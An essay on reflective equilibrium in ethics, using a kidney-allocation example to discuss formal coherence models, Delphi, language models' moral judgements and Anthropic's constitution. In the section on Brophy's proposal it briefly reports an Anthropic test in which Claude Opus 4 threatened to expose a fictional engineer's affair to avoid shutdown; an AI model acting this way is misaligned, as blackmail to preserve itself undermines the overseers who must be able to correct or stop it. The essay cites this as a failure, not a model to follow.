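When a person's judgement about one case conflicts with a principle she accepts, a statistical model can find the weights that best fit both, but it can't determine which of the two she should give up. Moral philosophers usually resolve such conflicts by seeking reflective equilibrium, a term John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

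*Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes a back and forth between judgements and principles. A person starts with her considered judgements, which Rawls's 1951 tests tried to separate from hasty or self-interested ones. She proposes a principle that would explain these considered judgements, looks for cases where the principle and judgements conflict, revises whichever has less support, and repeats this until they fit. A judgement or principle has more support if she is surer of it, if it fits more of her other views, and if she would still hold it after learning why she came to believe it.

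### Two rounds with kidney patients

Suppose Ruth has made four judgements about who should get a kidney:

| Judgement | How sure she is |
|---|---|
| Of two otherwise similar patients, the one who has waited longer should get it | Very sure |
| A new patient who will die within weeks should come before a stable patient who has waited ten years | Very sure |
| A surgeon should have no priority over an otherwise similar cleaner | Very sure |
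| A parent should come before an otherwise similar patient without children | Fairly sure |

In the first round, she proposes that the kidney should always go to whoever has waited longest. This explains her first judgement but conflicts with the second. She decides that waiting time matters because people with the same need should take turns. That reason doesn't apply when one patient will die before his turn comes, so she revises the principle. The most urgent patient now comes first, waiting time decides between equally urgent patients, and a lottery settles any remaining ties.

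In the second round, she checks the new principle against all four judgements. It fits the first three, but it gives a parent no priority over an otherwise similar patient without children. She asks why the surgeon shouldn't come before the cleaner. She thinks it is because a patient's claim doesn't depend on how much other people need that patient, and this reason seems to apply to parents too. She was already less sure of her judgement about the parent, and she realises she had been picturing toddlers. She gives up that judgement and keeps the principle.

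Someone else could start from the same four judgements and reach a different conclusion. He might be most confident in his judgement about the parent, and reason that a hospital can hire another surgeon but a child can't replace a mother. He would then add an exception for parents, and his judgements and principles would fit together as well as Ruth's do.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

Ruth has reached a narrow equilibrium, in which a few principles match her judgements after minor revisions. Rawls preferred a wide equilibrium, an idea Norman Daniels developed in a 1979 paper. In a wide equilibrium, a person's judgements and principles must also fit her background theories, such as her views about what a person is, how societies work and what morality is for. She must also consider rival principles and the arguments for them.

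In a narrow equilibrium, a principle may fit someone's judgements by accident, just as a pattern in some observations may not be a law of nature. Scientists become more confident that a pattern is a law when it also follows from a theory with evidence of its own. Daniels therefore required background theories to support a principle on grounds at least partly independent of the judgements the principle already explains.

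For example, Ruth may believe that public services should not rank people by their usefulness to others. If she believes this because of how she thinks courts should sentence people and how fire crews should choose whom to rescue, it gives her a new reason to accept her principle about kidneys. If she believes it only because of her judgement about the surgeon and the cleaner, she would be counting that judgement twice by using the belief to support her principle.

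According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Michael DePaul thinks this requirement is unnecessary, because considering enough cases would also expose an accidental fit. More cases would help Ruth, but they wouldn't reveal a bias that affects her judgements about every kidney patient, whereas a theory based on other subjects might.

Nobody can reach a wide equilibrium, because that would involve considering every plausible principle and every relevant argument. Rawls compared his theory of justice with only a few familiar rivals, and said this brought him closer to the ideal without reaching it.

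### Scoring an equilibrium

"Fit" and "support" are vague, and critics have doubted whether the method has any definite content. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answered them with a model that a computer can run. It represents a topic as a fixed list of sentences and the logical relations between them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a consistent set of principles from the same list. The model gives each combination of commitments *C* and theory *T* a score:

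*Z* = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness.

The three weights add up to 1. Each of the three measures equals 1 − *x*², where *x* is a penalty:

- **Account** is how well the theory fits her current commitments. The penalty is 1 point for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each thing it implies that she hasn't accepted, divided by the number of sentences on the list (counting a sentence and its negation as one).
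- **Systematicity** is how much the theory implies with few principles. The penalty is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves.
- **Faithfulness** is how many of her initial commitments survive. The penalty is 1 point for each one she has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of sentences on the list. New commitments cost nothing.

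Ruth's case needs a list of five sentences, her four judgements and her final principle. The principle implies the first three judgements and the opposite of the fourth. These are the scores for some of the positions she could take, with the weights that Beisbart and colleagues used in their examples (0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness):

| Ruth's position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total |
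|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the principle and gives up priority for parents | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| Accepts the principle but still puts parents first | 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 0.986 |
| Keeps only her first judgement and treats it as her whole theory | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.964 |
| Rejects the principle and treats her four judgements as four separate rules | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.802 |

The position she reached is the best one, but only by a small margin. Once she has accepted the principle, keeping her judgement about parents lowers the score by 0.04 times the weight on account, and giving it up lowers the score by 0.04 times the weight on faithfulness. If faithfulness had the larger weight, she would do better to keep putting parents first. So the decision about parents depends on which of these two weights is larger, and nobody knows how to set them. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this problem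 and suggest that the right weights might be part of the method itself, vary with the topic, or be up to each person.

The third row shows a flaw in the measure of systematicity. Any theory with a single principle gets the maximum score on this measure, even if nothing else follows from that principle. Ruth could therefore score 0.964 by abandoning three of her four judgements, much more than if she kept them all as separate rules. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) examines how often the model produces such trivial results and discusses other ways to measure systematicity. Freivogel and Cacean tested four versions of the model and concluded that its behaviour depends so much on the weights and the number of sentences that they couldn't say how well it performs in general.

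### Do different starting points meet?

The model also includes a procedure for reaching equilibrium. The procedure finds the theory with the highest score given the person's commitments, then the commitments with the highest score given that theory, and repeats these steps until neither changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the procedure always ends. It can still end below the highest possible score, because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments.

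In practice, the procedure usually reaches the highest possible score. Beisbart and colleagues ran it from 500 random sets of commitments on a list of seven sentences, and it did so 95% of the time. In three quarters of those cases, the final theory implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else. When they varied the weights at random instead, it reached the highest score 88% of the time. These results show that the procedure is good at finding coherent positions, but the score doesn't measure whether those positions are right.

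Two or more positions may also tie for the highest score. In one of their examples, a person accepts five sentences, and two rival principles each explain some of them equally well. The model breaks the tie at random, so two people who start by accepting the same five sentences can finish with opposite views on four of the seven sentences, though neither has made a mistake.

Later simulations with the same model used thousands of randomly generated sets of sentences and arguments. Among the starting points that led to a full equilibrium, about 77% led to only one. When two starting points on the same topic each led to exactly one equilibrium, they reached the same one only about 27% of the time. The process tended to bring people's positions closer together, even when they didn't end up agreeing completely. These percentages are weak evidence about real moral disagreements, because the sentences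 had no content and people who disagree about kidneys don't start from random views.

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models people who meet cases one at a time, as survey participants do. When a principle conflicts with an intuition, a simulated person can ignore the intuition, set the case aside, change the principle, or allow the principle to cover cases that match it less closely. Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the model so that each person would reach an equilibrium, but people still tended to reach different ones. This could happen even when they started with the same principles, shared intuitions and resolved conflicts in similar ways.

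Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that real people would find it even harder to agree, because the model makes the process easier than it is. But the simulated people in these runs never spoke to one another, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that discussion is what helps real communities agree. The model also has no background theories, which could rule out some of the competing positions. I think the result is a good reason not to expect people who reflect alone to agree, but it doesn't show how far they would agree after hearing one another's reasons.

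### Coherent prejudice

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that making beliefs coherent doesn't make them credible. People start with the judgements they feel sure of, and nobody has shown that feeling sure of a moral judgement makes it more likely to be correct. A man who despises foreigners can adjust his principles to fit his judgements about them, and his views will then be coherent but still prejudiced.

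Peter Singer made a more specific version of this objection in 2005. In the trolley cases, people are much more willing to divert the trolley than to push the man off the footbridge. Singer's explanation is that our ancestors evolved a strong emotional reaction to close-range violence, but not to killing with a trolley, which became possible only recently. He thinks this difference has no moral importance, and concludes that a method that gives such reactions a central role is mistaken.

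Defenders reply that a wide equilibrium can include Singer's own theory. Someone who accepts his debunking argument can revise her judgement about the footbridge, and someone who learns that the order of the cases influenced her can correct for that. Singer answers that a method which accommodates every criticism is close to empty. T. M. Scanlon largely accepts this but doesn't think it weakens the method much. The method still rules out treating any class of judgements as justified before reflection begins, or excluding any class of considered judgements from the start.

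The reply about background theories works only if those theories are independent. Prejudiced people often have theories about biology, history or what God wants, and may believe them because they support the prejudice. This is double counting under Daniels's requirement, but people are poor judges of why they believe things, so somebody else would need to check where the theories came from.

How much the objection matters depends on what a researcher wants to know. Brandt is right that coherence isn't enough to establish moral truth, but a man's coherent prejudice may be an accurate account of what he values. The researcher then has to decide whether a hospital should act on that prejudice, and further adjusting the man's judgements and principles can't settle that question.

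### Starting points and endings

Brandt also thought the method was too conservative, since people who start with bad views may never move far from them. Beisbart and colleagues reply that how conservative the method is depends on the weight given to faithfulness. Ruth's scores support this, but it also means that someone could make the method as conservative or as radical as they liked by changing that weight.

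Filtering the initial judgements can make the problem worse. Rawls would discard judgements in which a person has little confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right views who feels some attraction to equality but isn't sure about it. Discarding his hesitant judgements would leave only the views he holds most firmly, although he might have found good support for the others on reflection. Researchers who ask people how confident they are should therefore keep the hesitant judgements and use the confidence ratings to decide which to revise when judgements conflict.

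Alican (2017) complains in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics* that Rawls's procedure kept confirming Rawls's own liberal outlook. One would expect this if people's conclusions depend on the views they start with, but also if the liberal outlook were correct.

Rawls accepted that even one person might have no unique equilibrium. Scanlon advises people who reach different equilibria to trace their disagreement back to the step where they first diverged, and ask whether either of them made a worse decision there. Ruth and the man who favours parents could do this easily. They diverged when she decided that children's need for a parent was like patients' need for a surgeon. She might change her mind after hearing his argument that a surgeon is easier to replace than a parent.

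If they still disagree, Scanlon would say that both positions may be equally justified. That is a reasonable conclusion about two philosophers, but a hospital with only one kidney still has to choose who gets it. It could follow the principles they both accept, such as putting the most urgent patient first, and use some fair procedure to choose between a parent and someone without children.

### A proposal for language models

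*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) proposes using the wide version to decide which principles a language model should follow. Brophy thinks developers already do something similar when they collect people's judgements about a model's responses, write principles, test the model and train it again. In his view, revision in both directions is missing. In the version of Anthropic's method that he discusses, the model criticises and rewrites its responses to fit a written constitution, but a bad result doesn't lead anyone to change the constitution.

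Brophy's procedure has four phases. Developers draft principles with help from experts and the public. They then ask a wide range of people how an AI system should behave in particular scenarios, and compare the answers with the principles. Next, they examine both in light of ethical theories, law, psychology and evidence about social effects. Finally, they revise whatever conflicts, including the principles, and repeat the process as new cases arise. He reports no trial of the whole procedure.

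Developers could carry out the first two phases now. Anthropic has already done some of the same work by holding a public vote on a constitution, and OpenAI has done so by comparing its Model Spec with people's rankings. OpenAI's project also included a round of the revision that Brophy recommends.

The third phase is much less well defined. Evidence about how people misread a question can correct a judgement in a fairly clear way. But utilitarianism and its rivals conflict with one another, and because they all draw on intuitions about cases, they provide less independent support than Daniels wanted. Brophy suggests letting developers keep several equilibria, one for each framework, which avoids forcing a false agreement but doesn't settle which equilibrium the system should use.

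For the last phase, Brophy proposes a coherence score. Software would detect contradictions between a model's moral judgements, its principles and various ethical theories, and people would review the contradictions that persist. Language models can already flag many contradictions, so the score could feasibly serve as an alarm. Brophy also has training in mind when he compares the score to a "moral loss function", but using it as a training target would be risky. A developer could improve the score by making the principles vague or leaving out difficult cases, much as Ruth could score well by abandoning most of her judgements. The score also can't show which side of a contradiction should change.

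Brophy is inconsistent about whose judgements the principles have to fit. In his main comparison, the considered judgements are people's preferences and carefully chosen examples, but when he discusses adversarial testing, they are the model's own responses. A model's response should count against a principle only if people, after thinking about it, judge that the response was right and the principle wrong. For example, in one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. This conflicted with its principles, but it is no reason to revise a principle against blackmail. Brophy does say elsewhere that the designers do the real reflecting, since a language model may not hold beliefs at all.

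It is also unclear how a few designers can reflect on behalf of the public. Some political philosophers have interviewed other people and revised theories in response, and others use survey answers as the judgements that a theory has to fit. But when a survey answer conflicts with a principle, the researcher can either revise the principle or set the answer aside, because only the person who gave the answer can reconsider it. A workable method for kidney allocation would bring the same participants back, show them the principle that best fits their answers and the cases where it fails, and ask them whether to change the principle or their answers.

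### Anthropic's constitution of January 2026

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic wrote these down itself and explained its reasons at length, rather than deriving the values from a survey of people's judgements about cases. It uses the text in training, and generally prefers to rely on Claude's judgement in particular situations instead of giving it detailed rules.

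Part of the document describes a method very similar to reflective equilibrium. Anthropic asks Claude to treat ethics as an open subject, to take moral intuitions seriously even when they are hard to justify systematically, and to adjust intuitions and principles in light of each other. Anthropic also hopes Claude will reach a reflective equilibrium about its own core values, meaning it would endorse them after careful thought.

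However, Anthropic limits how far this reflection can change what Claude does. A short list of absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, holds however persuasive an argument for an exception seems. For now, Anthropic also wants Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other ethical views. It wants Claude to treat a conclusion that conflicts badly with values most people share as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. Rawls would let reflection overturn any conviction, but Anthropic has a good reason not to let a model do so, because a chain of plausible steps can lead to a terrible conclusion and nobody can yet verify a model's values. Anthropic can still revise the document, and says it expects to.

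The constitution gives no weights for waiting time or dependents in a choice between two kidney patients, so Claude would have to rely on judgement it acquired from human writing and Anthropic's training. People's ethical judgements influence the result, but nobody has recorded whose they were or how much each counted. Claude's agreement with the constitution can't fill this gap. Anthropic acknowledges that training on the constitution shapes this agreement, and so doesn't treat the agreement as strong evidence that the constitution is right.

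## Checking whether the inferred values are right

A model of someone's values can copy her mistakes along with her values. Researchers have no answer key that separates the two, so they rely on several indirect checks. A bad model is most likely to pass the checks that are easiest to run.

### Four checks, from weakest to strongest

The weakest check is to hold back some of a person's answers, fit the model to the rest, and count how many of the held-back answers it predicts. A low score shows something is wrong with the model. But a high score doesn't show that the model has her values right, because any habit that affects all her answers will help to predict them. If she tends to choose whichever patient appears on the left of the screen, a model that includes this habit will score higher than one that leaves it out.

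Predicting answers about a new kind of case is harder. Researchers could fit the model to answers about patients with no more than two dependents, then test it on patients with four. This would expose a model that had missed a threshold, but not a respondent's prejudice against obese patients, which would affect her answers about the new patients too.

Researchers can also compare the model with evidence they didn't use to fit it. If a woman's answers imply weights of 0.8 per decade of life and 0.5 per dependent, she should value one dependent about as much as six years of a patient's life. They could ask her how many extra years would make up for a patient having one fewer dependent. An answer close to six would support the model, although the same error could produce both results, such as a false belief about how long people with transplants live. If she says twenty years, the researchers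 won't know whether the model or her new answer is wrong.

The strongest check is to show people what would happen if a system acted on the values inferred from their judgements, and ask whether they endorse the result. Unlike a test of prediction, this lets them reject the values themselves. Suppose the woman does give a weight of 0.5 to having a dependent, as the model inferred. If two patients differ only in that one of them has a dependent, she will choose that patient about 62% of the time, but a system that always picks the patient with the higher score will choose that patient every time. She may find this unfair to patients without dependents, even though the model correctly predicted how often she would choose them.

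Endorsement can also mislead, because people may approve of a policy when it is described attractively. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that Americans preferred GPT-4o's moral advice to a professional ethicist's, but that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language, which could explain part of its advantage. People also judge only the consequences they are shown. In the kidney case, the people most affected are patients with a personal stake in the rules, so a hospital should also ask people without one and report any difference between the two groups.

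### The ceiling on prediction

Researchers can't interpret a model's accuracy without knowing how consistently the person answers the same case. If she gives her usual answer to a case 86% of the time, as people did on average for the controversial kidney pairs, then a model that always predicts that answer will be wrong about 14% of her answers, and no model can do better in the long run.

Suppose a model scores 80% on many such cases. Guessing would score 50%, so the share of the possible improvement that the model has achieved is

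(0.80 − 0.50) / (0.86 − 0.50) ≈ 83%.

Because she gives her usual answer only 86% of the time, a model that scores 80% must pick that answer in about 92% of the cases (0.92 × 0.86 + 0.08 × 0.14 ≈ 0.80).

The ceiling depends on which cases are in the test. If half are easy cases on which she is 99% stable, the ceiling rises to 92.5%, and a model at 80% has made only 71% of the possible improvement over guessing. The score for guessing also depends on the cases. If 75% of her answers favour the younger patient, a model that always picks the younger patient scores 75%. With a ceiling of 86%, a model at 80% then improves on that score by 5 points out of a possible 11.

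Because people disagree, a model that gives the same answer for everyone has a lower accuracy ceiling. On a pair that splits the public 53 to 47, it can match at most 53% of people's answers, however well it describes the public's values. To check whether such a model is right about a group, researchers should compare its predicted split with the real one. If a model scores well above the ceiling, the most likely explanations are luck or test cases that also appeared in the training data.

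### Delphi

The best-known system trained on crowd judgements is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Visitors could type a situation, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and get a short verdict ("it's bad"). *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the public sent it over four million queries.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations that they compiled from earlier datasets, including a small part of ETHICS. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), a fuller account they published four years later, describes the people who made the judgements as mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

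On examples held back from training, Delphi agreed with the crowdworkers 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, and 79.5% for GPT-4. Part of this gap probably reflects familiarity with the labels rather than a better grasp of morality, since GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when the researchers put some labelled examples in its prompt. Measuring how often a second group of crowdworkers gives the same labels would help show how close 92.8% is to the highest agreement a model could be expected to reach.

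Jiang and colleagues then tested Delphi on new kinds of case, writing 259 situations that add details to a simple act. For example, Delphi's verdict was that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong. When an added detail made people's judgements more or less favourable, Delphi's judgements moved in the same direction every time. In 74.5% of cases, Delphi's judgements also matched the size of the change.

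Delphi did worse when the researchers looked for specific biases. They combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted any disagreement as an error. Delphi's error rate was 1.3% overall, but 6% for statements about groups that differ in wealth or class, mostly poor and homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall error rate fell to 0.2%.

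They take the improvement as a sign that Delphi had learned people's aspirations against prejudice. Another explanation is that the two wordings mean different things. "People from North Korea have the right to..." can be read as a claim about what the North Korean government allows, so disagreeing may be correct. Either way, a user who treated the two wordings as equivalent could get opposite answers from Delphi about the same group.

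Other failures are harder to excuse. Delphi found it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people consider it unclean. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children reasonable and spending $15 million okay, but $15 billion wasteful. Visitors to its website also got it to approve of racism and genocide, and within days the site carried a disclaimer. Delphi could score well on held-back examples and still fail in these ways because those examples came from the same datasets as its training data, which contain few questions like those mischievous visitors ask.

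### The objection that accuracy is beside the point

Talat, Blix and colleagues argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022) that better accuracy would not make Delphi acceptable, partly because of problems with the data. Short descriptions leave out context that could change a judgement, and many labels aren't moral judgements. For example, Delphi called it bad for someone with a soy allergy to drink soy milk, which is a fact about health.

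Talat and colleagues mainly object that Delphi's answers tell users how to behave, whereas a survey can simply describe what a population thinks. When Delphi answers "it's wrong", it presents the average opinion as the correct one. Averaging works when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, because the ox has a weight that somebody can check. Talat and colleagues point out that in parts of Europe most people may hold prejudices against Roma, and that a system trained on their judgements could inherit those prejudices. Moral opinion also changes through argument, as it did about slavery, but nobody can argue with a trained model or hold it responsible.

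*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an earlier version of the critique, also objected that the researchers called their project diverse without giving evidence about who the crowdworkers were. The 2025 account does report the crowdworkers' demographics, which show that the group was not very diverse.

Jiang and colleagues answer the main objection by saying that they designed Delphi to predict moral judgements, not to prescribe moral truth, and that they don't endorse the judgements in the Norm Bank. Learning from many people's answers also lets researchers rely less on their own values than if they wrote the rules themselves. The Norm Bank includes judgements about manners and custom because some psychologists doubt that these can be clearly separated from morality, although this doesn't explain the judgement about soy milk. Jiang and colleagues accept that a model will learn the crowd's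 prejudices, and recommend correcting them with principles, as Rawls did when he moved from collecting judgements to reflective equilibrium.

One way to correct Delphi's mistakes is to retrain it on new crowd judgements of questions it had got wrong in public, many of them about social justice. Retraining reduced its errors on the human rights test from 1.3% to 0.7%. Another way is to use software that splits a situation into parts, applies ten general moral rules such as "do not kill", and finds the verdict that conflicts least with the rules and Delphi's judgements of the parts.

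The reply works for some uses of Delphi but not for others. Much of the objection would not apply if Delphi had phrased its output as a description, such as "Most of these crowdworkers would call this rude." But the researchers also used Delphi to choose the more moral sentences for computer-written stories, and other teams used it to steer software agents away from harmful actions. In those uses the crowd's opinion decides what happens, so someone has to justify using it as a standard, and 92.8% agreement with the crowd does not provide that justification.

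The researchers now describe Delphi's results more carefully. In the earlier paper, they wrote that it "predicts the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time. In the 2025 account, they describe the same figure as the rate at which its predictions match the crowdworkers' labels.

### Language models choosing between kidney patients

General language models have absorbed much moral opinion without anyone collecting judgements for that purpose. *Who Gets the Kidney?* compares nine such models, none newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), with people who had judged the same pairs of patients in earlier studies.

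When one patient was better on every feature, over 90% of people typically chose that patient, and the language models did too. On contested pairs, most models often favoured the patient most people had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, and less to waiting time. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents.

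The models also traded features off less flexibly than people did. People usually chose the younger patient over the lighter drinker, but they might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker.

Something similar happens with self-driving cars. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* uses the same measure as the original Moral Machine, the difference between the chances of sparing two kinds of character:

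| Preference | People | Most GPT-4o models |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | more than 0.5 |
| People crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| People over pets | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Young over elderly | 0.5 | 0.2 |

GPT-4o models exaggerated three preferences that people have and weakened a fourth, so one can't correct them by simply scaling everything down.

People also disagree with one another much more than a language model disagrees with itself. On 14 kidney pairs, 17% of people's answers went against the majority's choice. When the researchers put the same questions to each model 60 times, between 0.2% and 6% of its answers went against its own usual choice or the majority's, depending on how one counts a majority for a model. The researchers defend this comparison, even though a single model isn't a population, because a hospital would ask a single system again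 and again, so the relevant question is whether its decisions reflect the range of views among people.

Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model reproduces people's disagreements. If 83% of people chose one patient in every pair and 17% chose the other, a model that always gave the majority's answer would match 83% of individual answers. A model that chose each patient as often as people do would match only 0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 72%. Developers who select for accuracy will therefore tend to get a model that leaves out the minority's answers.

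Many people chose to flip a coin when the researchers offered this option, but the models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin flip with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller models, training them further on the first 30 decisions from each of 132 people. They tested the models on each person's next ten.

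| Share of answers predicted | Before | After | Before, with a coin-flip option | After, with a coin-flip option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Decision tree trained only on these answers | – | 78% | – | 64% |

Fine-tuning helped a lot, but a decision tree trained only on these answers did about as well as the best language model. The improvement therefore came from the people's judgements, and what the language models had learned about ethics beforehand added little.

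Fine-tuning also made the models choose the coin more often, but over 60% of their coin flips were on questions where the person had picked a patient. They also failed to choose the coin on over 75% of the questions where the person had flipped it. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the models' input described the patients but not the person answering. Still, a hospital that relied on such a model to identify the decisions people find difficult would get bad advice.

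### Estimating what whole countries value

In March 2026, Aliah Zewail and three colleagues published *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* in *PNAS*. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire about six moral values, including care, equality and purity. OpenAI released these models between 2022 and May 2024, so even the newest was nearly two years old when the paper came out.

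Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that researchers compared the models' estimates with answers from 90,802 people. The models overestimated how much people in Western countries such as the United States and Australia care about morality, and underestimated it for countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity.

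The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages and questioned the models in the same languages, but the models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) likewise found that a multilingual model's answers changed with the language but fitted survey data best for Western countries. Telling a model which culture to answer for is more promising but unreliable. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an evaluation across 107 countries in which this reduced bias for 71–81% of them.

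The survey also has weaknesses. Participants answered online, so they may be better educated and more internationally connected than other people in their countries. People in some countries are also more likely to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of content, which would raise their scores and make a model's estimates look too low. These problems could change the size of the gap, but the researchers found the same pattern with a second theory of morality and data from 63 countries.

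### The newest models

Newer language models very closely match people's average judgements of simple cases. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 727 people, representative of the United States in age, gender and ethnicity, rate short scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Half of the 144 scenarios were new, so the models are unlikely to have seen that half in training. The correlation between GPT-5's ratings and people's average ratings was 0.97.

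A correlation can miss errors of scale, though. It would be perfect even if a model's ratings were all exactly double people's average ratings. GPT-5's mean squared error was 1.00, so it was typically off by about a point. People's ratings of a scenario had a standard deviation of about 1.35, so the average rating from *n* randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of about 1.35² / *n*, or 0.9 for two people. The average rating from two random Americans would therefore estimate the national average slightly better than GPT-5 did. Qwen 3 32B, a much smaller model, had an error of 0.57, which made it about as accurate as the average of three people. Researchers could probably reduce these errors by rescaling the models' ratings, but they would need people's answers to know how.

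Dillion and colleagues also found much weaker agreement on questions about family and gender roles in 32 countries. GPT-4.1's correlation with national averages was 0.60. When they gave Llama 3.3 a person's age, sex, religion and other details and asked it to predict that person's answers, the correlation was only 0.28, which means the predictions accounted for about 8% of the variation in answers.

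Asking a language model the same question 500 times gave a poor picture of how people's opinions varied. Asking it directly what share of people would choose each rating, or how spread out the ratings would be, usually worked better. However, GPT-5's confidence was unrelated to the error in its estimate of the average, so researchers can't use that confidence to decide which estimates to check.

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and none of these comparisons includes a model released in 2026. Current models may be more accurate, but finding out would require testing them against people.

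### Can a model answer in people's place?

A language model is useful for preparing a survey. GPT-5's predictions of which scenarios people would find confusing correlated at 0.81 with people's own ratings, so researchers could use it to find unclear questions before paying anyone to answer them. A model might also give a rough first estimate of average opinion on a simple question in a country where researchers have already shown it to be accurate.

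For most other purposes in this field, language models fail as substitutes for people where the answers matter most. A hospital needs to know how people judge contested trade-offs, how individuals differ, and what groups with unusual views think, and the models have done badly on all three. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail concludes that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models.

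How researchers ask a question can also change a model's answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral choices. They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral views therefore don't hold up. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes experiments in which models favoured inaction and answered "no" more often than "yes". People are sensitive to wording too, but researchers can ask a person which of two conflicting answers she stands by. Her reply helps to settle what she values, whereas a model's reply is only another prediction.

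Some apparent failures come from bad questions. Dillion and colleagues re-examined an earlier test in which models did poorly on reworded scenarios, including one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. People found the reworded scenarios confusing and disagreed about them more. After adjusting for the confusion and disagreement, the gap between the original and reworded scenarios shrank from 1.08 points to 0.44 and was no longer statistically significant. But with only 30 pairs of scenarios, the data are still compatible with a real gap of up to about a point.

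Even if a model matched people's judgements perfectly today, researchers would need to keep checking it against new ones, because people can change their minds and the model's answers wouldn't reflect that. If researchers stopped asking people and trained new models on old models' answers, they couldn't tell when the models no longer matched people's judgements.

### When to go back and ask

A hospital that uses a model of people's values should report the model's accuracy alongside the ceiling, separately for different groups of people and kinds of case. An average of 80% could hide 85% for most people and 50% for a minority whose values the model has missed. The hospital should also report how much accuracy falls on new kinds of case, how often irrelevant changes in wording reverse a verdict, and how often the model picks a patient confidently when people are divided. If people reject the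 consequences of the model's choices, the hospital should report that even when every other result is good.

Some of these problems need a better model, such as one that allows for thresholds, while others need new judgements. If the model fails for one group, the hospital should ask more people from that group. If people reject a consequence, it should ask them why before changing any weights. It should also collect new judgements before using the model in another country, or for decisions that involve a kind of fact the original survey left out.

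Regular checks can reveal slower changes. Suppose a model scored 80% when the hospital adopted it, and the hospital collects 100 new answers to similar cases every few months. Chance will usually move the score by less than 8 points, so a fall to 70% would be a good reason to repeat the survey. For example, if a new treatment made dialysis much easier to live with, people might give less weight to waiting time. Refitting the model to their old answers would not reveal this change.
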